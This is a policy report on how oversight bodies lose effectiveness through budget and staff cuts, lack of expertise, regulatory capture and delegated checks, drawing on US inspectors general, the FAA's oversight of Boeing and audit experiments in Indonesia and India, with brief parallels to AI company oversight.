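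The most serious alternative explanation is the autumn 2025 government shutdown, which lasted 43 days, or 24 percent of the half-year that the Partnership studied. If every auditor had stopped work for those days and never caught up, the number of audit reports would have fallen by about 24 percent, more than the actual drop of 15 percent. In August 2026 the Partnership revised its analysis to allow for the shutdown's effect on late publication, but it did not adjust the counts of reports. The shutdown could therefore account for much of the average drop. It does not explain the differences between departments well, since a funding lapse that affected most of the government at once would not by itself cut one office's audits by 66 percent while other offices issued more.

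Lost staff explain the differences better. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the largest drops in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

Reports fell about twice as much as staff. This could happen because the law requires inspectors general to do some work, such as annual checks of information security, while most investigations are optional. Suppose an office has 100 staff, half of whom do required work. If it loses 28 people and protects the required work, only 22 of the other 50 remain, a drop of 56 percent. Optional work lets an inspector general follow a tip or a suspicion, so a staff cut may do more harm than its size suggests. The SEC's backlog similarly made it drop some of its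 most damaging cases. However, Education's audits fell even more than its investigations, so required work can't be the whole explanation there.

The years 2020 to 2024 are also a high baseline, because Congress gave inspectors general extra money to oversee pandemic spending. That money paid for 44 of the 279 staff in the Treasury inspector general's office in 2024 and was due to pay for none in 2026, so some of the decline would have happened under any president.

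The effect of acting leaders is almost impossible to isolate because Trump dismissed 11 of the 13 Cabinet inspectors general, which leaves hardly any offices for comparison, and the offices without permanent leaders were also losing staff and money. An acting leader may hesitate to start a long or politically risky audit, but a count of reports cannot show that hesitation.

Many agencies shrank as well. About a quarter of IRS employees left in the first half of 2025, compared with 15 percent of the staff who oversee them, so the number of overseers per 1,000 employees rose from about 8 to 9. The higher ratio was not a sign of better oversight, because an agency that loses staff may make more mistakes, which gives its inspector general more to check. The IRS had as many taxpayers as before and a new tax law to carry out, and current and former officials said the departures threatened its data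 security.

Report counts are also a delayed measure. Federal inspectors general together issued 1,999 reports in fiscal 2025, 2 percent fewer than the 2,042 issued the year before, and successful prosecutions rose from 3,675 to 3,957. Many of these results came from work that began before the dismissals. Counts for April to September 2026 will be a better test because most departments had no shutdown in those months. If the number of reports stays low, lost staff will be a more likely cause.

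### How inspectors general count savings

Supporters of inspectors general often argue that cutting them costs money. According to CIGIE, the offices produced $65.6 billion in potential savings in fiscal 2025, or about $17 for each dollar of their budgets. The total has three parts:

| Category | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Funds to be put to better use | $22.9 billion | Money that agencies could save or use better if they followed the recommendations |
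| Questioned costs | $22.1 billion | Spending that auditors challenged |
| Investigative receivables and recoveries | $20.6 billion | Fines, restitution and settlements from legal cases, and voluntary repayments |

The first two categories measure recommendations, which managers may reject. A questioned cost isn't always waste, because auditors also question spending that lacks records. In 2025, for example, the Agriculture Department's inspector general identified more than $548 million in unsupported costs in a relief program for farm and food workers because the agency lacked sufficient evidence of how it had checked the grants. Some of that money may have reached the right people. Agencies also disallow different amounts from those that auditors question, and CIGIE guidance on counting savings cites a 1984 GAO report on the disparity.

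The third category, again worth about $5 per dollar of budget, includes court-ordered payments that the government may never collect. The $17 calculation leaves out the costs of the prosecutors and other law enforcement agencies that also work on many of these cases.

The annual totals vary more than the quality of auditing could, so they can't be used to measure how well the offices work. The three categories add up to $41 billion for 2019, $93 billion for 2023 and $66 billion for 2025. The rise and fall came from funds to be put to better use, which were $14.6 billion, $74.6 billion and $22.9 billion in those years.

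Inspectors general also calculate their returns differently. *Rating Watchdogs*, from the nonprofit Project on Government Oversight (POGO), notes that one office may count one year of savings from a reform while another counts five. If a $1 million audit leads to a reform that saves $10 million a year, the first office would report a return of $10 per dollar spent and the second $50.

A high return can also mean that the department is wasteful. The health department's inspector general had the highest return in the Cabinet. In the Washington Examiner's *Here's how inspectors found $43b Washington could save*, a spokesman for the inspector general said that both the office's efficiency and the department's waste played a part.

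### Why the average is not the return on the next auditor

Even a perfectly measured average would not give the value of adding or removing one auditor. A hypothetical office has four teams that cost $1 million each, and it assigns the most promising cases to the first team, the next most promising to the second, and so on.

| Team | Savings from this team | Average return for all teams so far |
|---|---|---|
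| First | $40 million | $40 per dollar |
| Second | $20 million | $30 per dollar |
| Third | $8 million | $23 per dollar |
| Fourth | $4 million | $18 per dollar |
| Fifth, if the office hired one | $2 million | $15 per dollar |

The office can accurately report an average return of $18 per dollar, but a fifth team would return only $2 per dollar. Cutting the fourth team would save $1 million and lose $4 million, less than the $18 million one would expect from the average.

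Stein (2014) used official average returns to estimate how much waste and fraud had resulted from budget cuts at inspectors general and other agencies. By the same method, a 12 percent cut to every inspector general's office, about $470 million in total, would lose an estimated $8 billion in savings a year. The actual loss would be smaller if offices cut their least productive work first.

But offices can't always cut their least productive work first. If the law requires some of their work, cuts fall on optional investigations, which may be worth more than the average. Returns also vary within offices. Federal News Network reported around 2018 that a health care fraud program received 75 to 85 percent of the health inspector general's funding but accounted for less than half of the money the office recovered. The rest of the office's work therefore recovered at least three times as much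 per dollar. Moving money from the program to that other work might have raised recoveries more than a larger budget would have, although the program may also have deterred fraud, which recovery figures don't count.

Every version of the calculation leaves out deterrence, and this is the largest omission. If contractors bill honestly because they expect an audit, the auditor has nothing to recover and the measured return falls. The return on one more auditor could therefore be much lower or higher than $17. Natural experiments like those in bank supervision would give a better estimate.

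Inspectors general can find it hard to predict their own needs. In 2021, the Energy Department's inspector general set up a division to audit the contractors that run the department's facilities, whose contracts were worth more than $36 billion in 2023. GAO's *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (2025) concluded that the office had substantially underestimated the resources these audits would take.

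### Separate budget requests

Inspectors general already have one protection because Congress can see their original budget requests. The Transportation Department's inspector general used this protection for the 2027 budget, stating that a proposed 13 percent cut would substantially inhibit the office's work.

This protects an office only if Congress objects and its objection has an effect. Congress has resisted most of the budget cuts, but the inspectors general still lost staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that a congressional investigation questioned whether presidents always follow the disclosure rules. A stronger rule would require the executive to report unfilled posts as well as budget figures, so that Congress could see when an office has money for staff it isn't hiring.

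### Levies on the regulated industry

A levy makes regulated companies pay for their own oversight, so the overseer does not depend on annual votes in the legislature. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, charges these institutions an annual assessment and passes part of it to its own inspector general.

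Every year until fiscal 2027, the agency passed on the money on time. In autumn 2026 its director, William Pulte, set the inspector general's budget at $20 million, about a third of the $57.6 million the office had requested and more than 60 percent below the previous year's budget. The office told Congress that it would lose 70 to 80 percent of its staff and stop nearly all criminal investigations. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called the cut unlawful in a letter to Pulte, because the law requires an assessment that covers the agency's reasonable costs, including those of its inspector general. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026) reports that the office had earlier been involved in an investigation of Pulte.

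The levy protected the inspector general from Congress but not from the agency, which collected the money. Inspectors general funded by Congress had a separate account that their agency could not easily reduce. A levy would work better if the companies paid the inspector general directly at a rate fixed in law. An AI safety committee whose budget passes through the company's managers would be exposed to those managers in the same way.

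The people who pay a levy may also have too much influence over it. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), whose integrity committee investigates complaints against inspectors general, is funded mostly by their offices. The members vote on the rate, which will be 0.40 percent of their budgets in 2027 for the fourth year in a row. In fiscal 2025 the committee received 4,178 communications, opened 119 cases and completed four investigations. The White House also blocked the council's funding for fiscal 2026 until Senate Republicans objected.

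### Budget floors

A budget floor fixes an oversight body's funding or staff at no less than a set share of the overseen organization's. Some American cities set floors for the civilian agencies that investigate complaints against the police. When Chicago created its Civilian Office of Police Accountability in 2016, it set the office's budget at no less than 1 percent of the police department's, not counting grants. In 2019 New York City voters approved a floor for the Civilian Complaint Review Board. The city must budget for a board staff of at least 0.65 percent of the number of uniformed police officers, or about 228 people for a force of 35,000.

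The inspector general who oversees GAO, itself an auditor, also wants a guaranteed minimum budget. Since 2024, the office's budget request has gone to Congress without changes by GAO's head. The office still renewed its request for a minimum in autumn 2026, according to *Who Watches the Watchdog?* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

New York's mayor can waive the floor by declaring in writing that the city's finances require it, which is most likely in a budget crisis, when the board most needs the protection. A floor tied to the size of the overseen organization falls when that organization shrinks, even if its problems grow. If the tax inspector general's office had been guaranteed 8 staff per 1,000 IRS employees, its minimum would have fallen by a quarter in 2025 along with the IRS workforce, and the 120 people the office actually lost would not have put it below that minimum.

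If Congress guaranteed every federal inspector general at least 0.06 percent of agency spending, which is the average, Education's office would get about twice as much money, but the rule would not protect the offices overseeing Veterans Affairs and the IRS until after deep cuts. The bank studies suggest that a large organization needs less oversight per dollar than a small one, so a single percentage would suit few agencies. Legislators may also come to treat the minimum as the normal amount.

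A minimum budget would not have prevented the staff losses at the Treasury inspector general's office, where funding barely changed. New York's minimum applies to budgeted posts, which is closer to what Treasury's office lacked, but the city can leave those posts unfilled.

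## Expertise gaps and checks handed back to the company: aviation and Boeing

A protected budget lets an oversight body hire more people and examine more of an organization's activity, but the added staff are little help if none of them can judge the work they review. Their expertise determines how many problems they recognize.

Suppose a company submits 100 safety analyses and 10 of them contain a serious error. An expert with time to read 20, chosen at random, will find about two of the flawed ones. A reviewer who reads all 100 but cannot follow the mathematics will find none. Doubling the expert's hours would let her find about twice as many errors, but more time would not help the reviewer.

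A shortage of staff hours is also easier to notice than a shortage of expertise because it creates a backlog, as it did in the SEC's enforcement offices. An office without expertise can still approve everything on time. Its staff must either accept the company's analysis or reject it without being able to say why, and accepting it is usually easier. Directors who lack accounting expertise have the same problem with a company's accounts.

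### How a sophisticated company can capture its regulator

Economists call a regulator captured when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, explain how this could happen without bribes, friendships or job offers. They had in mind the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when international rules let banks use their own risk models to calculate their required capital. Some banks cut their capital to as little as 2 percent of their assets, unadjusted for risk.

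In their model a bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. In their numerical example, half of all banks are good. A good bank gets into distress 20 percent of the time and a bad one 80 percent. Tighter regulation costs society 4.4 units and avoids a loss of 10 units if the bank gets into distress, so the regulator should let a bank off only if he is at least 60 percent sure that it is good. Events then proceed in four steps:

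1. The bank searches for arguments against regulation, such as studies or stress tests, and pays for each search. At a good bank 80 percent of the arguments it finds support its case, and at a bad bank 20 percent do.
2. Each argument has a complexity between 0 and 1. The bank understands arguments up to 0.7. Half of all regulators are experts who understand everything, and the others understand arguments only up to 0.5.
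3. The bank picks one argument to present and hides the rest.
4. The regulator, who knows that the bank chose the argument to suit itself, decides whether to regulate.

Even a bad bank can find a favourable argument if it searches for long enough, so the regulator has to make the search harder by accepting only arguments above a minimum complexity. If all regulators were experts, the minimum in the example would be 0.432. A good bank would then need about 5 searches on average to find an acceptable argument and a bad bank about 19, so many bad banks would give up.

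The paper's formulas give these results for the example:

| Regulator | Good banks he lets off | Bad banks he lets off | Share of good banks among those he lets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Non-expert who admits it | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Non-expert who pretends to be an expert | almost 100% | 95% | 51% |

A non-expert regulator who admits his limits does as well as an expert, because he can insist on arguments simple enough for him to check. The harm comes when he pretends to be an expert because his future salary depends on seeming like one. An expert would either accept a complex argument or disprove it, so a non-expert who rejects one without disproving it reveals that he did not understand it. To avoid this, he accepts arguments he does not understand. Banks that suspect he is doing this can show him complex evidence that in fact supports regulation. When he lets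 a bank off, he is only 51 percent sure that it is good, barely more than the 50 percent he started with.

The problem gets worse as the bank becomes more sophisticated. Experts demand more complex arguments from a more sophisticated bank, and non-experts copy them. If the bank could understand arguments with a complexity of up to 0.94 instead of 0.7, a non-expert would understand none of the arguments that experts accept.

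Hakenes and Schnabel did not test the model with data, and the regulator in it considers only one argument and cannot hire an adviser. The model's most hopeful result also depends on the strong assumption that a simple argument is as informative as a complex one. This is roughly true of some bank rules. A regulator can limit a bank's borrowing relative to its total assets without understanding its risk model, although the limit will not reflect how risky those assets are. There may be no such simple test for an aircraft's flight-control software.

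Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, better-paid regulators and protection from career pressure. Their model also implies that an oversight body should make it safe for its staff to admit when they don't understand something, which costs much less than matching bankers' salaries.

### Pay and the revolving door

The size of the pay gap depends on who is compared. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Effect of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found that new employees at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, earned $51,630 on average, while new investment bankers earned a median of $90,560. The gap was much narrower at senior levels. Business Insider's *The Average Bank Regulator Is Makes More Money Than The Average Banker* quotes Paul Kupiec, who objected that regulators earn much more than the people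 they regulate, both on average and in comparable jobs. The average for banking includes branch staff, so it is poor evidence of what banks pay the risk specialists whose work regulators must judge. But Kupiec's claim about comparable jobs conflicts with Schwarcz's figures.

Some regulators struggle to compete for staff. After Signature Bank failed in 2023, New York's state financial regulator blamed staff shortages for gaps in its examination teams. Bloomberg Law's *NY Faces Pay Gap Challenges in Bolstering Bank Examination Staff* (2023) reports that low pay and competition from federal agencies made hiring difficult.

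Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 34,000 online CVs to follow people who had worked for US banking regulators. They estimate that 88 percent of those who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who joined in 2008. People with postgraduate degrees left about two years earlier than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. More people left for private jobs during economic booms, so regulators tended to lose staff when banks were expanding.

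The movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, known as the revolving door, could weaken oversight if officials go easy on future employers. It could also strengthen oversight, because banks pay for people who know the rules well, which gives officials a reason to learn them and enforce them strictly. Lucca and colleagues reasoned that if officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer would move to private companies when enforcement was strict. They found that more did, and that even more people joined the regulators at those times. They call this evidence naive, since total staff movements cannot rule out favours by individual officials. Officials who profit from knowing complicated rules might also make the rules more complicated than necessary.

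Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found evidence of leniency. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency for a year after they leave, but only if their base salary reached a set threshold. In payroll records for 22 million federal employees, salaries at 35 agencies clustered just below the threshold. They estimate that 31 percent of staff at these agencies held their pay down, by an average of $11,000, to keep their job options open. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2013, the clustering appeared only after the exemption ended.

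This is strong evidence that officials care about outside jobs, but the evidence that this makes them lenient is weaker. The 35 agencies issued fewer and less costly rules than other agencies, but they also had more independence and regulated better-paid industries, which could affect how many rules an agency writes.

The prospect of an industry job probably affects oversight differently depending on the regulator's role. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite research finding that patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and that aggressive SEC trial lawyers were more likely to get private jobs. Few people would notice if an examiner did a company a favour, while a trial lawyer builds a reputation in public. Investors seem to welcome the hiring of former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that when financial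 firms announced such hires, their shares rose by 0.6 percent more than their industry's, on average. Investors may have valued the former regulators' expertise or their influence.

Restricting regulators' moves to industry also has drawbacks. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that Lucca and colleagues warned that limits could make it harder to attract talented staff. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that the current one-year restriction has only small drawbacks, since abolishing it would raise recruitment by 0.1 percent and leniency by 1.3 percent. A long or general ban could have larger ones. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that regulators may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid jobs later, and propose conditional restrictions instead.

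Performance pay may not keep experts either. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, studied nine US financial agencies that introduced it between 1981 and 2006. Staff produced more regulatory documents, but voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 percent. Those who left earned starting salaries at least 53 percent higher than people who left comparable agencies. The reforms changed how agencies set pay, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a general pay rise.

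In aviation, the regulator depends on industry expertise more directly. Among 6,430 directors and senior executives of the largest US companies, 65 had come from the Federal Reserve but few or none from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). The FAA instead authorizes manufacturers' own employees to do much of its checking.

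### Why Boeing employees work for the FAA

In delegated oversight, a company's authorized employees act for the regulator and must apply its rules, whereas AI companies simply test their own products. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, explains that US law lets the FAA delegate tasks such as approving new aircraft designs. The agency had about 950 engineers and inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, and it had authorized about 80 organizations to do some of the checking themselves. One manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

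Boeing's authorized employees carry out inspections, approve designs and decide what to do about parts that differ from the approved design. They also used to issue the airworthiness certificate that clears each new aircraft to fly. The FAA took that task back for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after problems with both models.

Boeing pays and supervises these employees, and the FAA oversees Boeing's system for supervising them. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers and gave each an adviser at the agency. In *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020), a discussion on a pilots' forum, a self-described former Boeing designee recalled being able to phone the adviser with questions. Under the new system, the designee wrote, designees could answer the FAA's questions but could not call the agency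 themselves, so a five-minute conversation could take weeks to arrange. A Canadian designee in the same discussion reported speaking to the regulator several times a week, so delegation does not have to prevent direct contact.

The FAA delegates partly to save staff. In its response to the 2015 audit, it wrote that without the delegation program, aircraft production and repairs "would be unacceptably delayed". Delegation also gives the agency access to engineers who work with the newest technology every day. But a regulator that stops doing the analysis itself may lose the ability to judge the company's analysis.

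### Forty-two staff and 1,500 Boeing employees

In June 2020 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) published a timeline of how the FAA certified the 737 MAX. According to news reports citing the timeline, 42 FAA employees oversaw 1,500 Boeing employees who had authority to certify the company's work, or about one overseer for every 36 people.

The former designee called the comparison "somewhat misleading". The 1,500 worked across the whole company, and only some worked on the MAX. Many did routine inspections and paperwork that required little judgement. Only 500 to 600 were engineers who could rule that a design met the regulations, although that number might have grown since the designee left. Each FAA employee oversaw 12 to 14 of these engineers. The FAA also had a separate office to oversee Boeing's factories.

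The ratio is also a poor guide to what the 42 people could check. In the 2015 audit, an inspector responsible for nearly 400 authorized employees had reviewed the work of nine in a year, partly because of limited resources and travel. The inspector general's statistician thought almost 60 was an appropriate sample. If a tenth of the 400 did faulty work, a random sample of nine would miss all of them almost 40% of the time, and a sample of 60 less than 1% of the time.

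By the same formula, a group of 1,500 would need a sample of only about 65, because the required sample hardly grows with the size of the group. Forty-two people could probably review that many in a year, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the FAA had too few staff to judge the general quality of Boeing's checks. But a random sample of 65 would include any particular employee only about 4 percent of the time, so overseers need to know where to look to catch a single dangerous decision.

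### What more staff could have fixed

The inspector general's reports of 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2024 describe several problems with the FAA's oversight of Boeing and other manufacturers, only some of which came from a lack of staff. The 2015 audit found that the FAA had no effective way to determine how many staff it needed, which is not the same as having too few. Its staffing model used the average time that staff spent overseeing a company, regardless of the company's size, and left out the Boeing office, which was the largest, with about 40 people.

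The auditors saw signs of a staff shortage. Team leaders at four of the six offices they visited worried about staffing and a backlog of projects. When one manager asked for more people, the FAA refused and told the manager to borrow some from another office, which took about six months to arrange. In one year, the FAA had checked 16 of the 411 authorized employees who worked at suppliers' sites, and none of the 101 who worked abroad.

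Of the 159 FAA staff on the oversight teams, 70 did not complete the minimum number of inspections. FAA officials said the minimum was one checklist item a year, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. The auditors found that staff were confused about the requirement.

In 2021 engineers at the FAA's Boeing office were still struggling to balance certifying designs with overseeing the company, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). More staff could have eased that conflict, but they are a less convincing remedy for the problems described in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Over three years the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when its policy required 54, yet the inspector general concluded that the FAA's oversight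 was "not effective".

### Audits that missed the main risks

The FAA's main tools in 2015 were an 18-item annual checklist and an audit every two years. About half of the 123 findings from these audits at five companies were minor, such as a company using its marketing name on a technical document. In 2021 the FAA still had not adopted a method for directing its checks to the greatest risks.

By 2024 the FAA was rating the risk of each Boeing factory, but it had no way to rate risks inside one. Inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and that day's activity in the factory. A senior FAA official told the auditors that new inspectors often had narrow experience and chose the areas they already knew. A lack of expertise can therefore limit what inspectors examine as well as how well they judge it.

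Inspectors also rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involved more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits of one process each would have covered less than 5 percent of them. The FAA's audit system recorded details of a process only when an inspector found a fault, so staff couldn't easily tell which processes nobody had examined. Boeing had data showing in which areas and on which shifts work at its 787 assembly plant had to be redone, but FAA inspectors did not ask for it.

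In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA then sent about 35 people to audit 737 production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks, giving Boeing about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one to two weeks. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) reports that the auditors alleged 97 breaches of the rules at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. If all 35 worked full time, the audit took four to five years of one person's work, a modest amount for an agency of the FAA's size. But it combined more people and less notice than usual with a specific target, so the result cannot show which of these mattered most.

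### What the FAA's engineers did not know

A flight-control system called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development but did not submit certification documents about the change to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

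The DOT inspector general returned to the subject in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models.

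In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the regulator sees the evidence but cannot judge it. The case fits this model only loosely, because the FAA's certification engineers did not have all the evidence. The former designee was shocked to learn that the FAA had delegated the safety analysis of the MAX's flight controls. On earlier projects, the FAA had never delegated the designee's safety analyses, and its engineers had asked detailed questions about them. If this account is accurate, the FAA had people who could judge such work and gave the task to Boeing anyway. More engineers would not have helped unless someone had told them about the changes to MCAS.

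### Pressure on the authorized employees

Authorized employees check the work of the employer that controls their careers. In 2015, internal audits at four companies recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but FAA offices did not consistently use these audits to decide what to check. The FAA took formal action against Boeing over such pressure in November 2018, according to passages of the 2020 report quoted in the forum discussion. In 2021, the inspector general found that Boeing's system still did not ensure that authorized employees were independent.

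A 2020 law also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel concluded that Boeing's system "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", according to a letter from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which the committee published (2025). The panel thought this affected how well authorized employees could do their work. Committee staff also concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

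In a May 2024 survey of about 2,100 Boeing manufacturing staff, only 47 percent agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The survey covered factory workers in general, so it is indirect evidence about authorized employees.

A larger FAA could investigate complaints faster, but the people doing the checks would still work for Boeing. Like internal auditors, they can put their expertise to use only if they feel free to report what they find. The FAA could do more with its current staff by letting authorized employees contact its engineers directly and by enforcing its existing rules. The 2024 audit found that the FAA had not made Boeing supply enough detail about alleged pressure on these employees.

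### Returning authority to Boeing

In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the usual five, so it could check for improvements in areas such as interference and independence. In August 2023 FAA managers asked their superiors to let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates again, citing steady improvement. But the inspector general found that the FAA's own data showed more problems per inspection, and that the managers had not known about open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not yet decided on the request when the door plug blew out.

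The inspector general recommended that the FAA set measurable criteria before returning any authority to Boeing, and the agency agreed to do so by the end of September 2025. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for another three years. In late September it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The agency argued that this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. By May 2027, Boeing must have a formal system for identifying and reducing safety risks.

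Having Boeing's employees and FAA inspectors check aircraft in alternating weeks could produce better evidence about delegation than any of the inspector general's reports. If the two groups check similar aircraft, the FAA could compare the number of faults each group finds before delivery and the number airlines find afterwards. The comparison would be unreliable if Boeing could choose which aircraft to finish in which week.

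## When more inspection improves scrutiny and when it does not

The FAA did not design its alternating weeks at Boeing as an experiment, but economists have run experiments with government agencies in Indonesia and India, randomly assigning extra scrutiny to villages or factories. In Indonesia, guaranteeing an audit cut the money missing from village road projects by almost a third. In India, doubling the number of inspections barely changed how factories behaved.

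### Auditing every village road

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave the average village about $8,900, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of these projects. Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100 percent in 283 villages. He randomly assigned whole subdistricts to audits, because officials in a comparison village might have behaved better if auditors were due in a neighbouring village.

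Villages learned of the audit after their budget was fixed and before anyone had bought materials. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

To measure theft independently of the auditors, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers what they had earned. Olken counted the difference between the estimated cost and the village's accounts as missing money. Because some sand always blows away, he also built four short test roads without theft to see how much material the method would fail to find.

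In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 percent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in audited villages, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because one way of adjusting the comparison reduced it to 4.8 points, but a broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls gave about 9 points under every method.

The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages that had only received the warning. The threat of an audit therefore caused the improvement, which a tally of recovered money would not have included.

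Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but it was usually a breach of procedure, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper bids. They rarely had enough evidence to prosecute. If auditors could prove one theft in twenty, auditing every village instead of 4 percent of them would raise a thief's chance of being caught from 0.2 percent to only 5 percent. Penalties mattered too. Where the village head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated that only about 6 percent went missing under an audit.

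Some of the corruption may have moved into hiring, which the auditors did not examine when they checked the accounts and the road. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30 percent. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, although officials who feared an audit may also have wanted workers they trusted.

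Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suspects that auditing a quarter or half of the villages would have achieved most of the benefit for much less money. The trial compared only audit rates of 4 percent and 100 percent, so it cannot show what an agency would gain by going from 4 percent to 8 percent.

### What villagers' own monitoring added

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In about two-thirds of the villages, chosen by a separate lottery, he distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the project team explained its spending. Half of those villages also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

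Invitations to the meetings reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on losses of materials, which made up most of the cost. Workers who attended could defend their own pay, whereas the harm from a thinner layer of rock was small and spread across the whole village.

The comment forms cut missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads, who were tied to the village government, handed them out, the comments were more favourable and missing spending did not fall. A complaints system can lose much of its value to an overseer if the overseen organization runs it.

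*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyses Olken's data, separating the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing.

| | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations or forms | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations or forms sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Monitoring by villagers worked nearly as well as an audit where no audit was due, but had no effect where one was. Villagers who expected auditors attended fewer meetings and spoke less at them. Gonzalez and colleagues think these villagers may have felt that their efforts no longer mattered. Similarly, a director may skip the board papers in the hope that a colleague has read them.

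This evidence is weaker than the trial's main result, because it comes from dividing the villages into small groups years after the original analysis. If it holds, the combined effect of two sets of overseers can be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at a group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Factories that received them complied only slightly more often with pollution standards.

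Inspectors had been concentrating on the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The extra random visits went mostly to ordinary plants and found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

Extra inspections find more extreme polluters when inspectors have even a rough idea of where to look. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters. Twenty random visits will find two of them on average, but if inspectors choose the plants and are right three times in ten, twenty visits will find six. Duflo and colleagues estimated a similar ratio for Gujarat, where they found that inspections chosen by the regulator would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model fitted to their experiment, because the trial had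 no group in which inspectors chose where to make the extra visits.

The comparison leaves out two advantages of random visits. They keep inspectors from choosing to skip a friend's plant, and they give an unbiased estimate of how many plants break the rules, which an agency can't get by visiting only suspects. The researchers found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Inspectors who knew more about each plant could have targeted the same number of visits better.

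The Indonesian audits were also randomly assigned, and they worked. But audits had been rare in Java, so nearly every new one covered a project that nobody would otherwise have checked. Officials also knew an audit was coming early enough to decide against stealing.

### Auditors whom the polluter no longer paid

Gujarat also requires each of its more polluting plants to hire a private firm to audit it every year, with visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the same research group tested what happens when plants no longer choose and pay their auditors.

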